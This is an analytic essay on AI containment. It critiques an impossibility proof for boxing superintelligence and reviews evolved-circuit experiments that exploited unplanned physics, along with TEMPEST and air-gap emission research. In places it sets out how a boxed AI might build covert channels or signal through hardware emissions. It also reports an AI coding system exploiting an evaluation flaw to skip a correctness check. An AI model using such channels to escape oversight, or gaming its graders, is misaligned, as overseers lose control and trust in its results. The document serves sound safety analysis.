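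For example, T might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Mathematicians have searched for centuries without finding such a number or proving that none exists. A perfect test for harm would have to determine whether one exists to classify this program.

The paper calls a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. It assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Deciding when to stop the superintelligence would then require a test for harm that works on every such program and input, which is impossible.

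The proof is valid, but it depends on the second half of that definition, which requires a strategy to let every harmless program run. Without that requirement, the impossibility result no longer holds. A checker could allow only the programs it can prove harmless and refuse all the others, including the prime-number program. It would never let a harmful program run, though undecidability means it must sometimes refuse a harmless one. The paper's statement that even in the best case there will be a small but positive error rate is therefore misleading, since all the errors can be refusals of harmless programs.

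The theorem also doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs. In the 2021 version of *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca and his co-authors concede that it rules out only a single algorithm that works for every case. The 2016 preprint lacks this concession and moves straight from the theorem to another undecidable problem. The 2021 version also mentions formal verification, which works for restricted classes of programs, but dismisses it for superintelligence, arguing that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change would have to be too general and take in too much of the world.

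Undecidability is a fair objection to certifying the AI, but a much weaker one to certifying its container. An seL4 partition can run fully general programs, and no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary one of them would halt. The kernel's proof still covers them, because it is about the limits the kernel places on what programs can affect, and it holds whatever they compute.

Real computers also differ from Turing's machines in having finite memory. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without new input, it must be repeating itself and will never halt. The halting problem is therefore decidable in principle for finite machines. This is little help in practice, since even a kilobyte of memory allows more states than anyone could check. A time limit is more useful, because a supervisor can stop every program after an hour without determining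 which ones would have run forever.

The theorem has no bearing on whether physical leakage is possible, because its proof assumes the isolation that such leakage would break. Step 3 requires that running T cannot hurt anyone, and the paper's reason is that "a Turing machine is isolated from the external world". The 2021 version also begins by supposing a perfect box, in which experts test the AI to decide whether to let it out. Citing the theorem as evidence that an AI could get out through heat or radio is therefore a misreading.

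The result does count against a different plan: building an automatic test that classifies any AI correctly and releasing the ones that pass. Even there, the lack of a formal definition of harm is a more immediate obstacle. The paper avoids this by assuming that the programming language contains an operation called HarmHumans. A checker for a real AI would have to recognise harm in a sequence of ordinary instructions whose effects depend on what people do with the output.

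## Experiments in which evolved circuits used unplanned physics

A proof of isolation covers only the physical effects included in its model. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex searched for electronic circuits without using a model. A computer generated candidate circuits, set them up on real hardware and kept those that scored well, regardless of how they worked. People who doubt that an AI can be boxed often cite some of these circuits. The original reports are more specific than later retellings, and some of their claims are more modest.

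### Genetic algorithms and rewritable chips

A genetic algorithm is a search procedure loosely based on natural selection. It starts with a population of candidate designs, each written as a string of symbols, usually random, called a genotype. A fitness function scores each design. The algorithm then builds a new population, choosing high scorers as parents more often than low scorers. It varies the offspring by mutation, which changes a few symbols at random, and by crossover, which joins the start of one parent's string to the end of another's. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the best design may be far better than anything in the first population.

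The person running an evolutionary search must specify how to score a design, but not how to build one. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, contrast this with ordinary engineering. Engineers divide a complex system into parts and minimise the interactions between them so they can work on one part at a time. They also often synchronise a digital circuit with a clock, a regular pulse that keeps all the parts in step. These rules make a circuit easier to analyse. A genetic algorithm doesn't analyse circuits, so it doesn't need the rules, but it does need very many trials.

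An evolutionary algorithm can test circuits in a simulator or on real hardware. A simulated transistor has only the properties that programmers gave it, and Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, notes that standard design software models transistors in their conventional arrangements. A search that relies on such software can exploit little beyond those arrangements. In intrinsic hardware evolution, the algorithm scores each circuit by running it on a physical device, so anything the device does can affect the score, including behaviour that its makers never documented.

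The first such experiments needed a device that a computer could rewire thousands of times, and they used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip containing a grid of small logic cells. Stored configuration bits determine what each cell computes and which neighbours it takes signals from, so software can turn the chip into a different circuit by writing new bits. Engineers treat the cells as handling only 0s and 1s. Physically, each cell is a group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that its output normally goes to one of two extreme voltages. As the output switches, it passes through a continuous range of voltages between these extremes, which the usual design rules allow engineers to ignore.

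### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Thompson, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), described the first circuit evolved directly on an FPGA. The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, which has a 64 by 64 array of cells. He used a 10 by 10 corner of the array and let the evolutionary algorithm set 18 bits for each cell, so each genotype was a string of 1,800 bits, with about 10⁵⁴² possible strings. The algorithm could try any of them without damaging the chip, because the chip's internal connections run in only one direction and can't short-circuit each other.

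The chip received a square wave, a voltage that alternates between two levels, at either 1 kilohertz or 10 kilohertz. It was supposed to output a steady 5 volts for one frequency and a steady 0 volts for the other. An engineer with a clock could easily tell the two apart by counting clock ticks per cycle, since a cycle of the slower wave lasts ten times as many ticks. An engineer could also use a capacitor and a resistor as a timer. Thompson provided no clock, capacitor, resistor or any other component outside the chip.

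Without a clock or external timing components, the circuit had to use very fast parts to tell apart two waves with much longer periods. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one wave repeats every tenth of a millisecond and the other every millisecond. If passing through a cell took one second, the circuit would have to distinguish an interval of about five and a half hours from one of more than two days. Thompson reports that many people thought it couldn't be done.

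He used a population of 50 circuits. The best circuit of each generation passed unchanged into the next, and the algorithm bred the other 49, giving the top-ranked circuit about twice as many offspring as one ranked in the middle. Each new genotype had 2.7 mutations on average.

To score a circuit, the computer loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts in random order, five at each frequency. An instrument called an integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was

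fitness = (1/10) × |k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)|.

A circuit therefore scored well if its average output voltage differed greatly between the two tones. The vertical bars mean that it didn't matter which tone produced the higher voltage. The constants k₁ and k₂ were almost equal. Thompson adjusted them so that a circuit that passed its input straight to its output would score zero. When he made them equal, small measurement errors gave such circuits scores slightly above zero, and the search got stuck on them.

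The scoring also had to reward slight improvements. Earlier attempts, which scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, failed. The final formula took no account of the inside of the circuit.

None of the 50 random circuits in the first generation could do the task. The best produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and scored slightly above zero only because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output, but whenever the copied wave was high, the output also wobbled faster than the chip could switch between 0 and 1. The circuit was therefore already doing something other than digital logic.

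At generation 650, the output stayed high for the 1 kilohertz tone apart from occasional pulses, but it still copied the 10 kilohertz tone. By generation 1,400, it was mostly high for 1 kilohertz and mostly low for 10 kilohertz, and the waveforms looked strange. Thompson remarks that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 2,800, the output had reversed to low for 1 kilohertz and high for 10 kilohertz, and the only remaining fault was rapid glitching on the 10 kilohertz tone.

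At generation 3,500, the output looked perfect in a photograph of the oscilloscope screen, but a few rare spikes persisted until about generation 4,100. The search ran to generation 5,000 with no further visible change. The experiment took two to three weeks, and about 250,000 five-second tests took up almost all of that time.

### Cells that mattered without being connected

Thompson then worked out which of the 100 cells the final circuit needed. He first discarded the parts with no connected path to the output, which made up about half of the circuit. Some of the remaining cells might still do nothing useful, so he wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell fixed and picked another. Some cells had effects that were too small for the program to detect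 one at a time but that added up, so he checked those himself by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes.

The working circuit had 32 cells. Several of them, shaded grey in its diagram, have no connected path to the output and so should not have affected it, yet holding them at a constant value made the circuit perform worse. Doing this to grey cells in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a small delay before the output changed. Doing it to one in the bottom right severely disrupted the circuit, even though the result this cell computed was not passed to any other cell.

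Thompson concluded that the grey cells must influence their immediate neighbours through something other than the normal wires between cells. He suggested the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling as possible routes. Cells share power lines, so a burst of activity in one can slightly lower the voltage that reaches the next and change how fast it switches. His paper reports no measurement that would decide between the two possibilities.

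Fixing one cell at a time gave good evidence that the grey cells mattered, but showed much less about how. Two live signals were also routed through the bottom-right cell, so interfering with it may have disturbed those signals directly. Later analysis suggested that the grey cells affected timing, since they all lie on or beside the paths of signals whose delays are critical, and altering those delays in a simulation does similar damage.

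The grey cells also seem to be a refinement, and the basic timing seems to come from something else. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe the timing mechanism as a subtle analogue property, possibly parasitic capacitance, that changed the circuit's internal delays depending on the input frequency. Parasitic capacitance is the small, unintended ability of wires and transistors to store charge.

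The grey cells influenced parts of the chip beyond their own boundaries by a route that does not appear on the wiring diagram, but everything unplanned happened inside the chip's case. The experiment is good evidence that parts of a digital chip can affect each other in ways its designers left out of their model. It provides no evidence of a signal leaving the chip by an unplanned route.

### How closely the circuit fitted its conditions

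Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over a range of about 10 °C, the same range the chip had gone through during the search. To test it outside that range, he heated the chip with a nearby 60-watt light bulb, and later cooled it by opening all the laboratory windows on a cool, breezy evening. With the chip's case at 43 °C, the output for the fast tone kept dropping briefly to 0 volts. At 23.5 °C, the output for the slow tone kept jumping briefly to 5 volts. The circuit had no clock, so it could keep time only by the natural behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

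The search had tested the circuit on only two frequencies, but at its usual temperature the circuit also worked on others. It gave a steady 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kilohertz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kilohertz.

He also moved the final population to another 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been the best lost about 7 per cent of its score there, but another came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score, and after 100 more generations performance was perfect again. When he moved this new population back to the original region, the fittest circuit again lost some of its score, but another worked perfectly.

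Layzell writes more starkly that the circuit "failed to work" on another chip or another area of the same chip. The two accounts are compatible if a 7 per cent loss means that the output is sometimes wrong, which an engineer would call a failure. The circuit depended on details of one area of silicon, but a fairly short search could adapt it to another. That search had to score about 5,000 circuits in the new area, which would take some seven hours. Without those scores, the algorithm could not have identified which changes suited the new area.

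Thompson planned to make later circuits less dependent on a single chip and its operating conditions by testing every candidate on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would then score poorly. He didn't know whether the plan would succeed, but thought a search could be made to find general solutions more easily than specialised ones.

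### The gate that needed an oscilloscope

Nobody could probe the inside of the FPGA to see what its cells were doing. Layzell, also at Sussex, built a larger test bed called the evolvable motherboard. It had about 1,500 electronic switches, which a computer could open and close to connect plug-in components such as transistors in almost any arrangement. He could measure the voltage at any point between them. Each switch behaved like a small resistor and had slight electrical side effects of its own.

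Layzell's first task was a NOT gate, a circuit whose output is high when its input is low and vice versa. He started one search with a poor gate he had designed by hand. Over 470 generations its score tripled, mainly because the new version connected one leg of the transistor to the 0-volt line through several switches at once. Layzell had installed the switches to connect components, but the evolved circuit in effect used them as resistors. Resistors side by side have a lower combined resistance than any one of them, so the extra switches gave the gate the low resistance it needed.

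In another search he started from random circuits and allowed two transistors. After about 2,000 generations without a usable gate, a circuit appeared that scored consistently above zero, and some 50 generations later the search produced an almost perfect gate. The gate puzzled him because its circuit had no connection to the 0-volt supply line and so should not have worked. The oscilloscope he had attached to watch the output provided the connection by letting a tiny current flow to 0 volts through its internal resistance of 10 megohms. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working.

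This case is much better understood than the grey cells. Layzell swapped in other transistors and got almost the same score, so the gate did not depend on quirks of individual parts. Bird and Layzell add that the circuit worked in simulation once the simulation included a resistor in place of the oscilloscope. The physics was elementary, and the path was a cable that the experimenter had plugged in himself to observe the circuit, overlooking that this made the oscilloscope part of it.

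### The evolved radio

Layzell next used the motherboard to search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Engineers usually set an oscillator's frequency by letting a capacitor discharge through a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so he wanted a precise frequency without them. Bird and Layzell report that he used ten transistors and set a target of 25 kilohertz.

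Transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate. Early runs that rewarded only oscillation confirmed this. A search in which every candidate scores nothing has no way to improve, so Layzell also rewarded the strength of the output signal, even if the signal was only noise. His formula was

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f is above 60 hertz,

fitness = a if f is 60 hertz or below.

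The output's amplitude (strength) is a and its frequency is f, both averaged over twenty samples taken within 2 milliseconds. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in those samples, so f_min/f_max is 1 for a perfectly steady signal and smaller for an erratic one. The last bracket is largest when f equals the target. The constant k sets how much frequency counts relative to amplitude.

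Layzell set the limit of 60 hertz to exclude the most obvious signal in the room, mains hum, which is the faint 50-hertz signal that British electrical wiring induces in nearby circuits. So he had foreseen that a circuit might score by picking up a signal from its surroundings.

Ten of the 20 runs produced a real oscillator, within 1 per cent of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored highly but did not oscillate stably. Layzell examined them with an oscilloscope and found that their outputs were weak, about 10 to 50 millivolts, and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory, and that the signals stayed steady long enough for the circuits to score well in a 2-millisecond test.

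The formula rewarded amplitude, which favoured amplifiers, and an amplifier magnifies whatever reaches its input. The instrument that measured frequency responded only to signals stronger than 10 millivolts. Once a circuit had amplified a stray radio signal past that level, it could score for frequency as well as amplitude. The formula had no term for the signal's source, so a circuit would have received the same score whether it generated a steady 25-kilohertz signal or picked up an equally strong one from elsewhere.

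A radio receiver needs an aerial, which produces only a very small current. The circuit's input must have a high impedance, meaning that it strongly resists the flow of current, or there will be almost no voltage to amplify. In these circuits, the copper tracks on the motherboard served as the aerial and led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 megohms, although nobody had put either part there for that purpose.

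Bird and Layzell confirmed the high impedance with a hand test. When someone brought a hand close to many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose and stayed up until the hand was removed. It fell if the person was connected to earth. This shows that the circuits responded to very weak electrical influences from outside. The PCs are a plausible source of the signal, but the test doesn't show that it came from them. Bird and Layzell write only that this "seems" to have happened, and they report no test in which they switched the PCs off to see whether the signal disappeared.

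### Oscillators that depended on the room

Some of the real oscillators were also sensitive to their surroundings, and stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Layzell had used good power supplies and extensive filtering, but the circuits were apparently still sensitive to tiny disturbances in their supply voltage.

The circuits worked again when the computer set them up afresh, whether the soldering iron was on or off, so the iron was not supplying anything they needed. But they failed to start if the computer closed the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suspected that the oscillation depended on a starting condition, such as a charge left somewhere in the circuit, that only one switching order produced. The disturbance from the iron had presumably upset that condition.

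The successful oscillators were also hard to explain. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30 per cent. The circuits did not oscillate in a simulation that included all the parasitic capacitance the researchers expected in the real circuit. The programmable switches almost certainly played a part, but the researchers could measure only the connections to the switches, not the circuitry inside them.

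Most laboratories would consider Layzell's filters and good power supplies sensible precautions. They kept out the disturbances he had in mind as well as he thought necessary, but the evolved circuit was sensitive to the disturbances that remained.

### Pask's electrochemical ear

Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had built its own sensor in a comparable way. The British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated it in 1958. It was a dish of ferrous sulphate solution with small platinum electrodes in it. When current flowed between the electrodes, threads of iron grew along its path. The threads conducted better than the liquid, so more current flowed through them. Threads that carried no current tended to dissolve.

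Pask trained the device by giving it more current when it behaved as he wanted. The extra current let the threads grow further, but he did not specify their shape. Vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and the chemistry of the liquid also affected their growth. He could train a dish to tell a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one in about half a day. He also grew one system that detected magnetism and another that responded to changes in acidity.

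Bird and Layzell list what Pask's ear has in common with the evolved radio. Both devices existed in the physical world, and their basic parts had no fixed job and responded to many kinds of influence. They argue that a simulation could not have produced either device, because a programmer has to decide in advance which influences from the environment can affect which parts. A programmer who hadn't thought of radio would not have included radio waves in the simulation, so no circuit could have evolved there to receive them.

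Layzell's radio is a stronger example than Pask's ear of a search finding a physical channel that nobody asked for. Layzell wanted an oscillator and got a receiver by accident. Pask deliberately rewarded his device for responding to sound, so only the form of its sensor was unplanned, though his ear shows a wider range of possible channels.

*Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, credits both devices with new sensors, and one of them with new control parts as well. It does not claim that either device constructed a new effector. The paper uses Peter Cariani's classification, in which the most adaptive machines can construct both new sensors and new effectors for themselves.

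### What popular accounts get wrong

Many retellings say that Thompson's circuit used 37 logic gates, five of them unconnected. Thompson's paper gives a total of 32 cells, and he draws the grey cells as part of the working circuit. The larger number probably comes from Davidson's magazine article *Creatures from primordial silicon* (1997), which described 32 essential cells and "a further five" with no route to the output. Science Frontiers (1998), a digest of scientific curiosities, still gave 32 and said that some were unconnected. By the time Damn Interesting published *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), the two numbers had been added together to make 37.

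Some accounts add errors more serious than the miscount. Damn Interesting reports that disabling any one of the five cells stopped the chip from telling the tones apart, and names magnetic flux as the most likely cause. In the original experiment, disabling some of the grey cells had only a slight effect, and magnetism was one of several possible causes. The claim that nobody knows how the circuit works is out of date. Davidson quotes Thompson as not having "the faintest idea", but within a few years Thompson and Layzell understood most of it, apart from the physical source of the basic timing.

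Accounts of the radio also contain errors. Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) credits it to a team from Duke University, but Bird worked at Sussex and Layzell was at Hewlett-Packard by the time they published. The 2003 article by Bird and colleagues contained a more misleading error. It stated that "we achieved this" when describing the aerial and the high-impedance input, which implied that the researchers had built the radio on purpose. The journal later printed a correction that replaced "we" with "the circuits", and attributed the error to late editorial changes.

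The evolved radio received signals. Some people cite it as though the circuit had learned to broadcast, which would make it an example of an unplanned effector, and this is the error most relevant to boxing. Layzell's formula gave no points for transmitting, and neither paper reports that the circuit sent a signal to anything. If Bird and Layzell's explanation is right, the signals came from ordinary PCs elsewhere in the laboratory, which gave off radio waves as they ran.

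## Later searches on real hardware and how far the lesson carries to AI

For almost twenty years after the Sussex experiments, hardly anyone could repeat them. Thompson's method needed a chip whose maker had published what every configuration bit did. Xilinx discontinued his chip, the XC6216, soon after his best-known results, and makers of later FPGAs kept the meaning of the bits secret. The work became practical again when programmers outside the company deciphered the configuration format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern chip.

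### Evolved circuits on modern chips

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, first checked whether chips of the same model still differ. They chained 96 blocks of logic by hand into an oscillator and loaded identical copies onto four chips. The frequencies ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 megahertz, a spread of nearly 6 per cent. Such differences don't normally affect ordinary digital designs, because each clock tick comes late enough for the slowest part to finish, but they do affect the behaviour of a circuit without a clock.

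They then evolved an oscillator, a task Thompson had set before his tone experiment. The score was 1/|f − n|, where f is the target frequency and n is the number of pulses counted in one second. After about 75 generations, the best circuit reached the top score. An oscilloscope showed that its output stayed high except for dips at irregular intervals, and its rate later strayed from the target by up to 100 pulses a second. Whitley and his co-authors say one possible cause is that counting pulses over one second did too little to enforce regular spacing.

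The circuit also depended on its chip and its temperature, as Thompson's had. On two other chips of the same model it produced no output, and on a third it ran at a different frequency, about 30 kilohertz. When the team heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to 0 volts. Normal behaviour returned once the chip cooled. After being refrigerated, the chip took several minutes to warm up before it produced the evolved signal.

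Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022), in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, went on to evolve a tone discriminator on the same family of chip, with over 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as earlier attempts. So the task doesn't require Thompson's hardware. But success at the task isn't evidence of a hidden influence between unconnected cells, which someone would have to show by holding cells constant one at a time, as Thompson did.

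Some engineers now use these physical effects on purpose. In *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits*, Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) left out the clock so that an evolutionary search could exploit such effects. They wired 100 small logic elements together at random and evolved only the logical function that each one computed. One task was to repeat a stream of bits with a delay of three bits. The network had no memory cells, so it had to store the recent bits in the charge on its components and in signals still travelling round its loops. Each bit lasted 0.16 microseconds, so the network stored about half a microsecond of input. It reached 100 per cent accuracy in under 250 generations.

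### Evolution in a liquid-crystal display

If evolution can exploit the physics of silicon, it may be able to exploit other materials. Julian Miller and Keith Downing proposed liquid crystal for this purpose in 2002, and Miller later tried it with Harding and Rietman. *Evolution in Materio* describes how the three took the glass panel out of an ordinary liquid-crystal display and laid it over 64 electrical contacts. A genetic algorithm chose which contacts to connect to the input, the measuring device, the ground and several fixed voltages, and set those voltages.

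The display had to give a low output for a 100-hertz tone and a high output for a 5-kilohertz one. Some runs failed, and the best run's output was unsteady but clearly different for the two tones. When the researchers later reloaded the same settings, the display could no longer do the task, so the settings alone did not determine its behavior. Two or three more generations of evolution made it work again.

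Harding and his co-authors assumed that capacitance inside the display was filtering the signal, and argued that their switches had too little capacitance to do so. They wrote that more work was needed to prove that the liquid crystal was responsible. The search probably exploited some physical property of the apparatus, but nobody had established which one.

### Searches that exploited the scoring

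Other searches scored well because of a weakness in the test. In *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), a Bell Labs team evolved circuits on FPGAs that oscillated at a multiple of the target frequency but appeared to oscillate close to it. This error, called aliasing, can occur when an instrument takes readings at intervals. If it reads a voltage ten times a second, for example, an 11-hertz signal gives the same readings as a 1-hertz signal.

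The Bell Labs circuits also exploited the chip's physics. Their frequency changed with temperature and from chip to chip, and running the transistors below their specified voltage often produced more and better solutions. Harding and colleagues describe a circuit that produced a sawtooth wave, although a digital chip should produce a square wave. Layzell's oscillator experiment used a frequency converter that Bird and Layzell say prevented aliasing. That closed one loophole in the scoring, but his search found another by using stray radio signals.

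A search over computer code can exploit the scoring without any unusual physics. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with an evolutionary search to write faster code for graphics processors. A test program timed each candidate program and checked its answer. Outside programmers soon found that some of the reported speed-ups were false. Sakana said in a correction that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. According to the programmers, the test had already computed the right answer and left it in memory, where a candidate could read it and return it as its own result.

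### What the cases refute

*Superintelligence Now!*, an essay in How We Get To Next, retells the story of the evolved radio as a warning that a superhuman AI might similarly hijack "the NASDAQ or a swarm of nanobots or the internet itself". It says the circuit settled on "a reliable sine wave", confusing the circuits that seemed to pick up radio with Layzell's stable oscillators.

Even without the exaggeration, the cases refute one argument for boxing, namely that a machine can't do a job if it has no part for it. Layzell's motherboard had no purpose-built aerial, and the network that remembered three bits had no memory cells. A parts list records what designers meant each part to do, but a search that scores only results can use the parts for anything they are physically able to do.

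The claim that a boxed AI could find a hidden channel and use it to affect something outside is much stronger. The circuits support it only if the AI's situation resembles theirs in the ways that made their results possible.

### Feedback from the real hardware

Both searches used feedback from many trials. Thompson's search measured real circuits about 250,000 times. Norman-Tenazas and colleagues scored 100 networks on 2,000 digits each in each of 10,000 generations, or about two billion responses, to reach almost 60 per cent accuracy at recognising handwritten digits. If an unplanned physical effect improved a score even slightly, the search could keep it and build on it.

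A language model learning to predict text gets a different kind of score. For each word it assigns a probability p to the word that actually comes next, and its loss is

loss = −log p.

A method called gradient descent then calculates how each of the model's parameters affected the loss and adjusts them all to reduce it. If two versions of the model assign the same probabilities but one makes the power supply hum in a pattern, they get the same loss, so training doesn't favor either. The calculation also treats the model as mathematics, with no term for heat, sound or radio waves.

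A model might still produce a patterned emission by accident. But training wouldn't reward it for reaching a receiver, so the model wouldn't tend to get better at it.

Feedback also has to reward partial success. Whitley and colleagues could not start evolving circuits until a random one scored above zero, which usually took a few dozen tries. A search for a message that works on an outside device may have no such starting point. Suppose the device accepts only one sequence of 40 bits. If near misses get no response, a blind search needs about 550 billion tries on average. If the device reports how many bits are correct, the search can flip one bit at a time and find the sequence in about 40 tries.

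### Training that would supply the feedback

Some kinds of training expose a model to the physical behaviour of its hardware. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. If the reward is based on how fast the model's code runs on a real processor, anything that affects the measured time also affects the reward, including the contents of caches, leftover data in memory and the chip's temperature. The model could learn to exploit these effects even if nobody had told it about them.

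Training several agents together on one machine could go further and produce a covert channel between them. Suppose two agents earn a shared reward for coordinating, but their builders strictly limit the messages they may exchange. If one agent's heavy memory use slows the other's programs, the second agent can learn to treat the delay as a signal. The shared reward then improves both the sending and the receiving that the channel requires.

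A model that learns to control physical equipment, such as a cooling plant, also gets a reward based on measurements of the real world. It could learn that vibration or electrical interference changes a sensor reading in its favour. If a separate computer grades only the text of a model's answers, however, the model gets little or no feedback about its hardware's emissions. That separation is weaker if the grading program runs on the same machine as the model.

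An AI can also get feedback after training. If it can write and run programs, read an accurate clock and check the processor's temperature, it can experiment within a single session and keep whatever works. A microphone or camera would let it observe some effects outside the computer. A builder who wants to withhold feedback therefore has to consider the AI's tools as well as its training rewards.

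Scoring an AI's actions in a simulator removes much of this feedback, but only for effects that the simulator leaves out. Harding and his co-authors mention simulated experiments with single-electron transistors, which work best close to absolute zero. At a slightly higher temperature, the search made a logic gate work by using thermal noise, which should have been a nuisance. It could do this because the programmers had included noise in the simulation.

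### Sensing and acting

An AI trying to affect the world through radio would have to send signals, whereas the evolved radio only received them. The physics is closely related, since copper tracks that pick up radio waves also emit them when they carry a varying current, but the search problem is very different. Layzell's search adjusted a receiver to signals apparently already in the room, and it could test whether each adjustment helped by measuring the same circuit it was changing.

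A boxed AI can adjust only the sending end. The receiver stays as built, and its makers usually tried to make it ignore stray signals. If the AI gets no information about the receiver's response, it is in the position of Touchette and Lloyd's blind controller.

Software on an ordinary computer would also struggle to develop a new sensor. Braccini (2024), in *Metasensor*, writes that little work has followed Pask and Thompson in evolving physical sensors, mainly because the material of most sensors can't change. He argues that designers must deliberately make such evolution possible, since artificial systems don't get it "for free" as organisms do. The lack of research is weak evidence about what a system could achieve if it tried, but software does face physical obstacles. A program can't rewire the transistors it runs on, and engineers design digital logic to turn slightly disturbed voltages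 back into clean 0s and 1s.

That design does much less to prevent emissions, so for a program on a standard computer, sending a signal may be physically easier than sensing one, the opposite of what Layzell's search found.

### Fragile effects and robust ones

An evolved circuit that stops working on another chip of the same model seems a poor guide to what a widely used AI might do. Large models train on thousands of processors and then run on others. If an effect helps on one processor and hurts on the next, training is unlikely to preserve it. Bird and Layzell make a similar point that organisms in stable environments can specialise, while general solutions appear only where conditions vary a great deal.

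Training on many machines would therefore favour effects that all of them share, such as the extra power a processor draws when it works harder. Engineers already know about most of these and can measure and reduce them. Effects that would surprise them are more likely to depend on fine details of one device, though an unintended aerial might work on every board with the same layout.

Fragility is less reassuring if the system can adapt to the hardware it is running on. The liquid-crystal display recovered in two or three generations of about a minute each, and Thompson's circuits also recovered, more slowly, after he moved them. An AI that could measure its own effects might tune a signal to the machine it was running on, and some escapes would need to work only once. Without such measurements, it would have to guess which version of the signal suited that machine.

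### Whether blind search sets a lower bound

People who expect boxing to fail have a strong reply to this. A genetic algorithm found a use for stray radio waves with no information about transistors or radio, so they argue a system that understood electronics should find at least as many unintended uses for its hardware.

The argument works if the intelligent machine has at least the same access to the hardware and the same number of trials. It could then run the genetic algorithm itself, so it could do no worse, and its knowledge would let it skip many hopeless designs. The argument doesn't hold if the machine has less access. Thompson's search could rewire the circuit and measure the result in each trial, while an AI that can only write answers on a screen can't do either.

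Knowledge can replace some trials. In the 40-bit example, an AI that had read the sequence in a manual would need only one try. Many devices follow published standards, so this advantage could be large. It is much smaller when the AI needs facts about one particular piece of hardware, because no manual records the tiny differences that made an evolved circuit work on one chip and fail on the next. Even Bird and Layzell, with an oscilloscope and a simulator, couldn't fully explain their own oscillators.

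The evolved circuits show that hardware can be used in ways its designers missed, and a capable AI with good measurements might find more of these ways than blind search did. But in each experiment the search received a score for every attempt, so none of them tested whether a system could aim an unplanned signal at a receiver whose response it never saw.

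## Measurements of what ordinary computers give off

Security researchers have tested the sending side far more thoroughly. Some eavesdrop on computers' unintended emissions. Others plant software on a computer with no network connection and have it signal to a nearby receiver. The planted software is more like a boxed AI, which would also be inside the machine and might be able to choose what to send. But the experimenters also supply a receiver, which a boxed AI may lack.

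### Radio

A circuit gives off radio waves when the current in it changes, and the changes depend on what the machine is doing. The US Army and Navy once used a Bell Telephone device to encipher teletype messages. During a test of the device in 1943, a Bell researcher happened to notice that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the device moved on a step. After studying the spikes, the researcher could read the message being enciphered.

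The story comes from *TEMPEST*, an internal history that the US National Security Agency has declassified with some passages blacked out. Jeffrey Friedman wrote it in 1972, according to Schneier (2009) in *The Discovery of TEMPEST*. TEMPEST was the agency's cover name for the problem of machines leaking information through their emissions.

The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit such faint signals outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers set up in a New York building across the street from a Signal Corps cipher centre, about 80 feet (24 metres) away. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75 per cent of the text the centre had been enciphering. Nobody inside had helped them, but they had an advantage because their own company had made the machine.

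When the agency later examined its other cipher machines, every one it tested gave off radio waves. NSA puts the range at half a mile or more in some cases. An early rule required stations to control the ground for 200 feet in every direction. The agency chose 200 feet because it was the largest zone it thought most stations could maintain. Nobody had measured whether that distance was safe, although interception from further away would have been very difficult with the instruments of the time.

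Most of this work was secret until 1985, when the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck published an account of reading a computer screen from a distance by picking up its radio emissions with little more than a modified television set. *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* confirms that a modified television can demonstrate the effect, but says that reading text from a modern high-resolution screen requires special digital equipment to separate the signal from the noise. Amateurs can now get such equipment. Some flat screens leak at least as much as the old tube screens did. Kuhn concludes in *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* that the risk is still acute where the need for protection is high.

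*Air-Gap Covert Channels* (Carrara, 2016), a doctoral thesis, gives the most useful figures for deliberate signalling. It reviews experiments on computers with unmodified hardware. Eavesdroppers had picked up emissions from old tube screens kilometres away and from flat screens up to 10 metres away. Planted software deliberately sent data to an ordinary AM radio at 50 bits per second, and to the FM radio in a mobile phone a few metres away at up to 480 bits per second. The FM channel worked even with the monitor switched off.

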